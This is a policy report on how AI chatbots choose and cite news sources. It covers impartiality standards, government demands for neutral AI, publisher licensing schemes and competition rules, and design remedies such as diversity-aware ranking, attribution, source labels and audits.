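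Now the user asks, "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" Two of the papers report that it does not, and the third has interviewed a campaigner who believes it does. The evidence overwhelmingly shows that it does not. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published by Anders Hviid and colleagues in 2019, found no increased risk of autism among those who had the vaccine. Here the narrow set of sources does little harm, and adding more campaigners for balance would make the answer worse.

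| Standard | Rent caps | MMR vaccine and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half for, half against | Half the answer supports a false claim |
| Fairness doctrine | A reasonable opportunity for the main opposing views | Depends on whether the regulator considers the question controversial |
| Due impartiality | Significant views, weighted, with the evidence on tenants and supply | A clear no, which may explain where the claim came from |

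The difficult cases lie between these two, where a question is partly factual and people disagree about how settled the facts are, and someone has to classify them. In November 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, changed its website to dispute the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. A regulator that relied on the government to define which questions are settled would have had to change its view of the correct answer overnight, although the research had not changed.

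### Governments that ask for neutral AI

The most prominent official demand for neutrality is an American executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for shutting down a system if the government ends the contract because the supplier broke these principles.

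The order does not regulate chatbots sold to the public, and suppliers can show compliance partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. It also does little to address reliance on a few licensed publishers. A chatbot that quoted the same three newspapers in every answer could comply, as long as its developer had not chosen them for their politics.

The first principle is reasonable and resembles due accuracy. The second is harder to apply even-handedly, because the order singles out one side's ideas. Its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars and politicians disagree about how well these concepts describe American life. A neutral answer would set out that disagreement, but a cautious supplier might prefer a model that avoids the subject. The vague standard and large penalty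 create an incentive like the one that worried critics of the fairness doctrine. This could affect the public too, since companies often sell versions of the same model to everyone.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is a matter of opinion, and an official from the president's party is badly placed to judge which order is neutral. China's rules go much further. Since August 2023 they have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

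The history of American broadcasting suggests that officials can apply pressure without issuing a ruling. Hazlett and Sosa recount that Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, called the heads of CBS about once a month for two and a half years, while the White House threatened trouble over station licences. In 1973 CBS stopped analysing presidential speeches immediately after they ended, and resumed only after a memo about a White House meeting leaked. CBS's chairman denied giving in. AI companies don't need broadcasting licences, but government contracts and export permissions could give officials similar leverage.

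Magarian, who supports reviving balance rules for broadcasting, proposes barring government officials from filing complaints, or at least making them disclose any complaints they helped to file. Germany limits politicians and other state representatives to a third of the seats on public broadcasters' supervisory bodies, following a 2014 ruling by its Constitutional Court. Either safeguard could work for an independent regulator of AI answers, but would do little about the American order, because the government is the customer and writes the contract terms itself.

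## Collective licences, compulsory licences and competition rules

Licensing and competition rules affect whose articles an AI company can use and whom it pays for them, while balance duties apply later, to the wording of an answer. Many proposals for such rules borrow from the music business or from American cable television, where Congress tried both a set fee and free bargaining.

### The set fee for cable

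In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that cable systems did not infringe copyright when they picked up broadcasts and passed them on to subscribers, so the systems paid nothing for the programmes. Congress wanted them to pay, but it was impractical for a cable system to get permission from the owner of every film, series and match on every station. The Copyright Act of 1976 therefore created a compulsory licence, which lets a cable system retransmit any station the FCC allows it to carry, without the programme owners' consent, for a fee set by law. The fee depends on the system's revenue and the number of stations it carries from outside its area. A panel of copyright judges now divides the money among the programmes' owners.

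Small stations gained easier access to cable but little income. An operator could add a station without negotiating a licence, but it could also leave the station out, which is why must-carry rules came later. The fund paid for programmes, and small stations made few of their own. When the fund was first divided, for 1978, film and syndication companies got about three quarters of the money, and stations got about 3% for their own programmes, such as local news.

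The price also affected how many stations people could watch. In 1982 the body that then set the rates decided that large cable systems must pay 3.75% of their basic subscription revenue for each distant station they added under newly relaxed FCC rules. Many systems dropped stations rather than pay. An AI company that pays for every extra source would have a similar reason to use fewer.

### Bargaining for consent

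The 1992 cable law let commercial stations give up guaranteed carriage and instead bargain for payment for their signal, on top of the copyright fee. In the first round of talks, the largest cable companies refused to pay cash, and several networks accepted space for new channels instead. Stations could later sell to satellite and telephone companies as well. Annual payments grew from about $200 million in 2006 to more than $10 billion by around 2020.

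A television station that few viewers would miss gains little from the right to withhold its signal, because cable companies can do without it. In 2014 Congress barred separately owned stations in the same market from negotiating together. Five years later it let small cable companies bargain jointly with large station owners, which strengthened those companies but not small stations. The market for AI news deals works in much the same way, since contracts have mostly gone to publishers whose absence an AI company would notice.

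### Collectives that sign for many publishers

A licensing collective negotiates for many owners at once, collects the money and shares it out, as music societies have done for songwriters for more than a century. The RSL Collective, a non-profit launched in September 2025, wants to do this for websites worldwide. It grew out of Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets site owners set the terms for AI software's use of their pages in a machine-readable file. A publisher that posts the file can also join the collective.

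In 2026, the Reuters Institute described a collective licensing plan with about 1,500 members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press, Reddit and Wikipedia. An AI company would pay one price for everything the members offer, and members could withdraw particular articles or opt out of licensing to a particular company. At the time, the plan was not yet in force and members were still reviewing it.

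A village newspaper could afford to join a blanket licence even if it could never recover the cost of its own contract. The licence would also spread any advantage of being a paid publisher over 1,500 members instead of a dozen or so. But an AI company could license them all and still rely on Reuters for every answer.

Almost the whole Danish press, including private newspapers and the public broadcaster, negotiates through a collective called DPCMO. Google, Bing and three smaller search engines have interim agreements to show snippets of members' articles, although Google and DPCMO disagree about the price. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Denmark's collective prevents that one publisher's politics from dominating, but the result so far is that no Danish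 news organisation has a contract with OpenAI, so ChatGPT has no licensed Danish source.

The company ProRata supplies publishers with an AI search box for their own websites. The search box answers only from licensed content, so it cannot cite an unlicensed newspaper. ProRata estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and divides half of the advertising revenue accordingly. It has more than 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications.

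### SPUR's members and its first standard

The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) in February 2026 to agree on common technical rules and terms. The coalition does not license anything, and its members still make their own deals. In October more than 40 organisations joined, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026).

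Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that the coalition has over 80 members in more than 20 countries. They include press groups from Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, so the coalition extends well beyond the North American and Western European publishers that hold most of the licensing contracts.

Stanciuc reports that SPUR's first standard, also published in October, lets AI companies log each time they fetch, draw on, link to or show an article and share the log with the article's publisher. Any scheme that pays by use needs such records, because without them publishers have to accept the AI company's own count. The standard will help only if AI companies adopt it.

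### Licences that publishers cannot refuse

Famous publishers can stay out of a voluntary collective, and AI companies can decline to buy from it. Under a statutory licence, an AI company could use every publisher's work at a rate set by law or by a regulator. A Brookings commentary notes that a European Parliament study recommends this as the main framework. The commentary favours a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals. It also calls for explicit requirements to include local and independent media, similar to must-carry rules.

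India has one of the more detailed official plans. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory licence for AI training, with no opt-out. A government-appointed body would set the royalties, and a single organisation would collect them. The plan concerns training, so it would do little to change which newspapers a chatbot quotes.

Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, pushes large platforms to pay for news but does not create a copyright licence. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a non-profit collective divides among outlets mainly by the hours their journalists work. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI company facing a high price could likewise drop news and answer from government websites and Wikipedia.

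In the United States, publishers that bargain together risk breaking antitrust law. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have exempted small and mid-sized publishers, but it stalled after a Senate committee approved it in 2022.

IPPR has proposed a gentler route for Britain, according to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* It wants a taskforce with an independent chair and members from broadcasting, print and local news to build agreement on collective licensing. IPPR wants the deals to cover a wide range of publishers. The taskforce would work out the price and how to divide the money, so including local news among its members could matter considerably.

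### Dividing one fund

Suppose an AI company pays £10 million a year to a collective of 100 newspapers. Five national papers together get 80% of the citations and employ 400 journalists each. Fifteen regional papers get 18% and employ 40 each, and 80 local papers get 2% and employ five each. The collective could divide the money by citations alone. It could pay every member a flat £20,000 and divide the remaining £8 million by citations. Or it could divide the money by number of journalists, roughly as Canada does.

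| Method | Each national paper | Each regional paper | Each local paper | All 80 local papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations only | £1,600,000 | £120,000 | £2,500 | £200,000 |
| £20,000 floor, rest by citations | £1,300,000 | £116,000 | £22,000 | £1,760,000 |
| Journalists employed | £1,333,000 | £133,000 | £16,700 | £1,333,000 |

The floor raises a local paper's income almost ninefold and cuts each national paper's by about 19%, so the national papers might leave and negotiate alone. If they did, and the AI company cut its payment in line with the lost citations, the fund would shrink to £2 million, and the floor for the other 95 members would take £1.9 million of it. A collective that is generous to small outlets therefore needs either large publishers willing to subsidise them or a law that keeps the large ones in.

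Paying publishers by citation also rewards volume. A site that rewrites 300 agency reports a month may earn more than one that spends the month on a single investigation. The American copyright judges faced a related problem with cable television and gave weight to surveys of how much operators valued each type of programme, as well as to viewing figures.

A minimum payment per outlet creates a different risk, because someone could register 50 websites full of AI-generated text and claim £1 million. Paying outlets by the number of journalists they employ avoids both problems, but it gives the least to one-person outlets, and someone has to check the payrolls.

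### Britain's rules for Google

The CMA is strengthening publishers' power to refuse. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google runs the service. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, Google must let publishers withhold single pages or whole sections of a site from its AI search features and from its other AI services, such as Gemini. Google must also credit publishers clearly in search and give them data on clicks. The CMA gave Google nine months, until early March 2027, to implement everything.

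Some publishers told the CMA that they could not realistically opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page. A German case supports them. In 2014 Axel Springer stopped Google from showing snippets from several of its titles, saw its traffic from Google search fall by almost 40%, and allowed them again after about two weeks. A newspaper that withdraws alone loses clicks to competitors that stay. A joint withdrawal would put pressure on Google, but it could itself break competition law.

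In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would take 12 months to see how the early measures worked before deciding whether publishers need further help to get fair payment terms. If the period runs from June, the decision would come in mid-2027 at the earliest. The CMA told a House of Lords committee in July that it was ready to bring forward work on payment if the requirement did not secure a fair exchange of value. One sign it will watch for is new deals between Google and publishers.

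A separate rule more directly addresses whether licensed publishers get better treatment. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June, forbids Google from considering its commercial arrangements with a publisher, or whether the publisher has opted out of AI features, when ranking and presenting unpaid search results, including those inside AI features. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers could act on. The rule takes effect on 17 December 2026.

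The rule will probably do more to prevent a problem than to solve one. Audits have found little sign that Google favours its partners, while the evidence of an advantage for partners concerns ChatGPT, which the rule does not cover. The rule applies only to search, so it also excludes the Gemini app. Neutral criteria can still produce concentrated results, so Google complies if the BBC earns 41% of the news links in AI Overviews on merit.

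### The European inquiry and cases elsewhere

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. The Commission then asked publishers about Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). The questions covered whether publishers plan to use the opt-out and which commercial factors affect that decision (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). If almost all publishers are reluctant to use it, that would suggest the opt-out gives them little real choice.

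The inquiry was still gathering evidence in October, when five French publisher groups submitted material on the launch of AI Overviews in France. Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

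Turkey has moved faster than Britain on payment. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports an interim order of 8 October that lets news sites leave Google's AI features and stay in search. The order also gives them a right to non-discriminatory terms based on value, which Britain has postponed.

AI companies other than Google are starting to face similar questions. The CMA is investigating Meta's terms for using British businesses' content in AI, and expects to gather evidence until January 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*).

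Google accepts part of the case for payment. Brooker (2026) reports in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that Google said in a June policy paper it was testing partnerships with websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more factual. Google also defended its right to train on public web pages.

### Dependence and the right to refuse

Every paid scheme makes publishers depend more on AI companies, which Brookings calls a "double bind" when the same companies also take away the publishers' readers. Under a collective licence, a hundred newspapers lose money at once if one large buyer stops buying. But an AI company that dislikes one newspaper's reporting can't easily punish it, because the company pays the collective, which divides the money by formula. For a local paper, that protection may well outweigh the added risk.

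A compulsory licence would also take away publishers' right to refuse, which they use to bargain and some also use to keep chatbots from misreporting their work. Readers might benefit, since the BBC's articles would become available to ChatGPT. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, is another obstacle. It expressly allows compulsory licences for retransmitting broadcasts but permits exceptions to the right of reproduction only in narrower cases.

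An opt-out would meet most of these objections, though the strongest publishers would be the most likely to use it. That may be acceptable. American cable has combined a set fee for programmes with private bargaining over signals since 1993. An AI company could similarly license The New York Times by contract and use village weeklies under a compulsory licence, which would give it a much wider pool of publishers than it licenses today.

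### Paid but not cited

None of these licences requires an AI company to use the material it has paid for. Canadian outlets receive Google's money whether or not Google's products link to them, and a citation formula with a minimum payment would pay a local paper even if no AI answer had ever quoted it. Such payments can still help diversity by keeping newspapers open for AI answers to draw on, though this benefit comes slowly and indirectly.

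Yahoo's November licence from the Internet Licensing Collective offers an early chance to test whether membership affects how often AI answers cite a publisher. Researchers could compare Yahoo's citations of members and similar non-members before and after the licence, if someone saved the earlier answers. Whatever the licence's terms, the search software still has to find a small newspaper's article and rank it high enough for the model to use.

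## Design changes that could widen the range of views

An AI company decides which articles its model uses, how the model presents them, and how much of this users can see or change. It could change all three without a new law. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly in experiments rather than in products people use.

### Ranking for variety

Ordinary ranking scores each article by how well it matches the question, so copies of one agency report can fill most of the top places. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998, instead picks articles one at a time and penalises any that resemble those it has already picked. At each step it takes the article with the highest score:

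score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest article already chosen

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) has a setting, λ (lambda), that the designer chooses between 0 and 1. At 1, MMR is the same as ordinary ranking, and lower values put more weight on variety.

In this invented example, a user asks whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The system has room for three articles and λ is 0.7.

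| Article | Relevance | Similarity to A | Second-round score | Third-round score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. National paper, agency report on the plan | 0.90 | – | chosen first | – |
| B. Regional paper, same agency report | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| C. Business paper, shopkeepers object | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.410 | chosen second |
| D. Local paper, bus passengers in favour | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
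| E. Motoring magazine, guide to parking | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.260 | 0.170 |

A is chosen first because it is the most relevant. B's score then drops by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 because it is almost identical to A, and C is chosen second with a score of 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.41. In the third round, D's penalty grows slightly because D resembles C (0.45) more than it resembles A, but D still scores higher than B. The model receives A, C and D. Ordinary ranking would have given it A, B and C, leaving out the bus passengers in D.

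Too much weight on variety makes the selection worse. With λ at 0.3, MMR picks A, E and D. The parking guide comes second because it resembles A the least, and the shopkeepers' objections are left out.

### When variety costs accuracy

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested MMR on factual questions that each needed two separate passages to answer. In a collection with few duplicates, MMR lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one from 50.8% with ordinary ranking to 47.6% at λ = 0.7 and 41.6% at λ = 0.5.

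The result reversed when the researchers filled the collection with near-copies. Ordinary ranking then found 52.7% of the passages needed to answer the questions, and MMR found 74.9%. This test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies came from the needed passages. In a milder version, where the duplication came from cutting documents into overlapping extracts, MMR led by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points across six datasets.

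News is probably closer to the second case, since so many papers print the same agency copy. But a story that only two outlets have covered is closer to the first, so a fixed setting will be wrong some of the time. Brouillette and colleagues propose switching to a variety-seeking method only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. They estimate the number of distinct documents from how similar the results are to one another. By their formula, A, B and C count as about 1.8 articles. A question with two sides needs at least two, so the rule would switch on MMR, which would choose A, C and D, counted as about 2.5. The check adds only about 20 millionths of a second per question.

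Those questions had right answers, however, and MMR is weaker at finding different opinions. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used survey responses and debate arguments with viewpoint labels. With room for 1,024 tokens of text (roughly 750 words), MMR covered 92.2% of the viewpoints on average, barely more than the 91.4% covered by picking texts at random. Ordinary relevance ranking covered 85.7%.

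The likely reason is that MMR compares topics and wording. Two texts can take the same side in different words, while opposing texts such as "raise the charge" and "don't raise the charge" can be worded almost identically. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that similarity-measuring software does poorly at finding texts by the side they take, but improves substantially when trained to do so. Duan and colleagues trained a small ranking program on labelled examples to predict which text would add a missing viewpoint, and it covered 95.9% of viewpoints. Its lead over MMR is tentative because two of the four test sets had only six questions each.

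### Limits per owner

A simpler rule would limit each owner to, say, two of every five articles. The software would go down the ranked list and skip an owner's articles once that owner had reached the limit. Google has had a similar rule for websites since 2019, when it said its search results would usually show no more than two pages from the same site. An owner limit would go further by counting Welt and Bild together, or the three Swiss sites that belong to SRG.

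An owner limit is easy to explain and check. It would not have removed article B from the example, though, because two papers with different owners can print the same agency report. A company would also need a penalty for near-copies.

Rigid limits can also narrow the range of views. Duan and colleagues tested a method that sorts texts into groups by similarity and takes at most one from each. On a set of debate claims, it covered 94.8% of the viewpoints, compared with 93.0% for MMR. On a set of European survey answers, it covered only 25.0%, compared with 84.3% for MMR, because the limit kept out useful texts even when there was space for them. An owner limit could fail in the same way in a country where one group owns most of the press, or on a story that one newspaper broke. Lifting the limit when no other article is relevant enough would avoid most of this problem.

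### A separate search for each side

Re-ranking can only choose among the articles a search has found, and in Chen and Choi's test those articles usually missed at least one known perspective. A system could instead list the main positions first and search for each. On the congestion charge, it could run one search for effects on shops and another for what bus passengers' groups want.

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, built a system that works this way. It writes a first answer and lists the viewpoints in it. It then asks the model for a viewpoint that is missing, searches the web for evidence on it and writes another answer from that angle. It repeats these steps until it has ten answers. The researchers compared it with simpler methods by having each method produce ten answers per question, and measured what share of all the claims in them were distinct. An AI model rated the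 quality of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on political and social issues:

| Method | Distinct claims | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 42.7% | 4.92 |
| Ordinary search | 40.3% | 4.75 |
| Search re-ranked with MMR | 42.9% | 4.74 |
| DIVERGE | 75.1% | 4.85 |

MMR barely changed what the model wrote, which suggests that better ranking or more licences may not be enough on their own. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows its sources, the more their mix of positions carries over into the answer. Both can be true because a one-sided set of articles tends to produce a one-sided answer, but a mixed set doesn't guarantee a mixed one.

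The 75.1% is for ten answers taken together, and the model was told to write each one from a new angle. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and condensing ten into one would lose some of the variety. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of the system's weaker answers and found that 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and 17% dwelt on side issues.

The system also costs more to run. Ten answers to a question cost $0.175 on average, against $0.074 with ordinary search, or an extra $101,000 per million questions. Both methods took about 31 minutes to produce all ten answers because they spent most of that time fetching web pages one after another. A product would have to run the searches in parallel and write far fewer answers. It could also reserve the method for contested questions. With one added line of instructions, the system recognised questions with a single factual answer 99% of the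 time and stopped after the first search.

### Saying who holds which position

Even when the model's sources cover both sides, its answer may blend them. A blended sentence about the congestion charge might be "Critics worry about the effect on shops, while supporters expect better bus services." An attributed version would be "Shop owners interviewed by the Business Post expect to lose customers who drive in; the bus passengers' group quoted in the Evening Echo wants the income spent on more frequent services." The attributed version takes 31 words instead of 13, but readers learn who is speaking, what they want and where to read more.

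Some systems deliberately blend opposing views. *AutoJourn* (2026) builds on *PerSphere* (2024), a framework for finding and summarising opposing perspectives. It has a model write one summary of the arguments for a claim and one of those against, then merges them in neutral language without emotionally charged phrases. Merging is fair to both sides, but it also removes some of what distinguishes a partisan newspaper's argument from a moderate one's. A company could skip the merging step and show the two summaries side by side.

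AI companies could also get much of the benefit by giving models better instructions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes instructions for summarising several news articles on one event. They tell the model to attribute every contested claim to its source and, if sources conflict on an important fact, to give both versions "rather than silently adopting the most widely repeated one". The last instruction is particularly useful for news, where the most repeated version may come from a single agency report printed in 20 newspapers.

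Attribution also has limits. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method for tracing each statement in a summary to a passage in a source, but warns that the source itself may be wrong. Models can also credit the wrong speaker. If a shopkeeper tells the Guardian that the charge will ruin shops, a summary could present this as the Guardian's own claim and give the newspaper a political position it does not hold.

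### Who sets the reliability threshold

Neither MMR nor an owner limit tests whether an article is true. Suppose the example included a sixth article, from an anonymous website, with a made-up story about a secret plan to ban all cars. Its relevance is 0.80, and its similarity to A is only 0.20 because nobody else reports the plan. It would score 0.50 in the second round and beat the shopkeepers' 0.41. A false story can therefore score higher under MMR because it is unique. In the Hamburg study, asking ChatGPT for more variety brought hyper-partisan sites into its answers.

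A rule that favours variety needs a reliability threshold, so that the software drops unreliable sources first and looks for variety among the rest. Whoever sets the threshold holds editorial power, even in a research prototype. Hu and colleagues' system, for example, ignored social media, PDF files and a list of blocked sites. Leaving out PDFs would exclude many official reports and campaign groups' submissions, which may be where a minority position appears in full.

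A strict threshold could shut out small outlets, such as village newspapers, that rating organisations may never have assessed. Treating unrated sites as unreliable would undo much of what the variety rule achieves. A company could instead accept unrated sites that have a named editor and a public corrections policy. The threshold should also be based only on factual accuracy, so that a newspaper with unpopular opinions but sound reporting passes.

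Because OpenAI seeks out trusted publishers as partners, it could easily treat a contract as proof of reliability. The variety rule would then only vary the mix of licensed publishers. To guard against this, a company could publish its criteria for reliability, let outlets appeal and keep its licensing staff out of the decision.

A company's threshold is less worrying than a government's because readers can switch to another chatbot. But they will only switch if they know how the thresholds differ.

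### What the companies disclose

In their public statements, the companies don't say whether their software limits how many sources share an owner, looks for opposing views or favours partners. OpenAI says ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources. It told City AM that it was the only major AI company to have partnerships with leading British publishers, although Google had announced a paid pilot with the Guardian the month before. According to Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says*, OpenAI added that careful design can strengthen trust in what people see online. Google says its AI features can show more diverse links than an ordinary search, and Perplexity stresses that it follows robots.txt.

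IPPR wants standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news that show where answers come from and how they are shaped. According to Tobitt, the labels should also explain how the system selects sources and give users more active choice. Interface recommends similar labels as a long-term measure, alongside fair ranking and attribution rules. On an answer about the congestion charge, a label might state that the answer uses three articles from three owners, that one of the publishers has a contract with the AI company, and that two newspapers which covered the story block its crawler. The last item would be the most useful because a list of links doesn't show which sources are missing.

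A company could also put a short note such as "paid partner" beside a citation. This would take little work, because the company knows whom it pays, and most of the large deals are public. Readers' reactions are harder to predict. Some might read the note as an advertisement and trust the article less, while others might see it as a mark of quality. The company could find out by showing the note to half of its users and comparing what the two groups click and trust.

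### Whether users respond

Labels alone would probably not change much. *KI-generierte Antworten bei der Informationssuche* (Heßler, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey by the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk of 1,200 people aged 16 to 69 in Germany. In the survey, 84% called transparent sources very or fairly important when they look for information, yet 19% of those who used AI summaries in search engines had never noticed that the summaries contained links.

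| Searches in the past week in which people clicked a link | In the AI summary itself | In ordinary results below it | In chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 29% | 36% | 25% |
| About half | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Fewer than half or none | 40% | 34% | 44% |

The table covers only people who had been shown links, and it relies on their memory. Actual clicks are probably much rarer, given how few visitors chatbots send to publishers.

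Most users also don't see a problem that a label would fix. For both search summaries and chatbots, 71% rated the variety of perspectives as very or fairly good, though readers can't easily tell which arguments an answer leaves out.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised experiment on news site labels, published by Kevin Aslett and colleagues in 2022. Some Americans installed a browser extension that showed reliability ratings beside links in their search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites, though the heaviest readers of such sites seemed to improve somewhat. A label on AI answers might do even less, since it would appear beside a finished answer instead of a list of links to choose from.

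Labels could still have an effect even if ordinary users skip them, because journalists, regulators and competitors read such disclosures. A company that has to print "four of five sources are paid partners" under its answers may decide to change its mix of sources.

### Letting readers choose

In Heßler's survey, 84% of respondents trusted ordinary search results, compared with 57% for AI summaries and 50% for chatbots. Heßler suggests that people may trust search more because they feel they choose the sources themselves. Source settings would give users back some of that choice.

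Google's Preferred Sources feature, which it began extending worldwide in December 2025, lets people pick outlets they want to see more often among the top news stories in search. Google said people click on a site twice as often after choosing it. Much of the increase may be because people choose sites they already like, but it suggests that some readers use such settings when they are easy to find.

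An AI answer system could offer the same choice, along with options to leave out an owner or always include a local paper. But a reader who chooses the BBC in ChatGPT would still get no BBC content as long as the BBC refuses access, and people may pick only outlets they agree with. A setting that adds preferred outlets without removing the others would be a reasonable compromise.

Default settings matter more than any of these options because most people never change them. IPPR also proposes public funding for a BBC-led AI news service, which would give readers an alternative set of defaults but would have to make the same decisions about ranking and reliability.

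### Audits with fixed questions

Outsiders can check whether these changes work by putting the same questions to a product at regular intervals. IPPR's 100 queries were a start, but a test of that size can miss large changes. If an outlet appears in 58% of 100 answers one month and 48% of 100 answers the next, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers each month, the same gap would be about 4.5 times its standard error. Repeating the same questions also helps, because differences between easy and hard topics then don't affect the comparison. Since the sources can change overnight, an auditor should also spread the questions over several days.

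Auditors need a version of the product that matches what the public uses. The Hamburg study found large differences between ChatGPT's web version and the developers' interface, so access to the developers' interface is a poor substitute. Auditors also need a list of the articles the system fetched but did not cite. Without it, they can't tell whether the search results lacked an opposing view or the model left it out. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search. An AI company outside those rules could offer the same access voluntarily.

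Companies may tune their products to a published set of questions. Auditors could publish half of the questions and keep the other half secret, replacing some in each half every few months. If a product's answers become more varied only on the public half, the company has improved its test results without improving the answers most people get.
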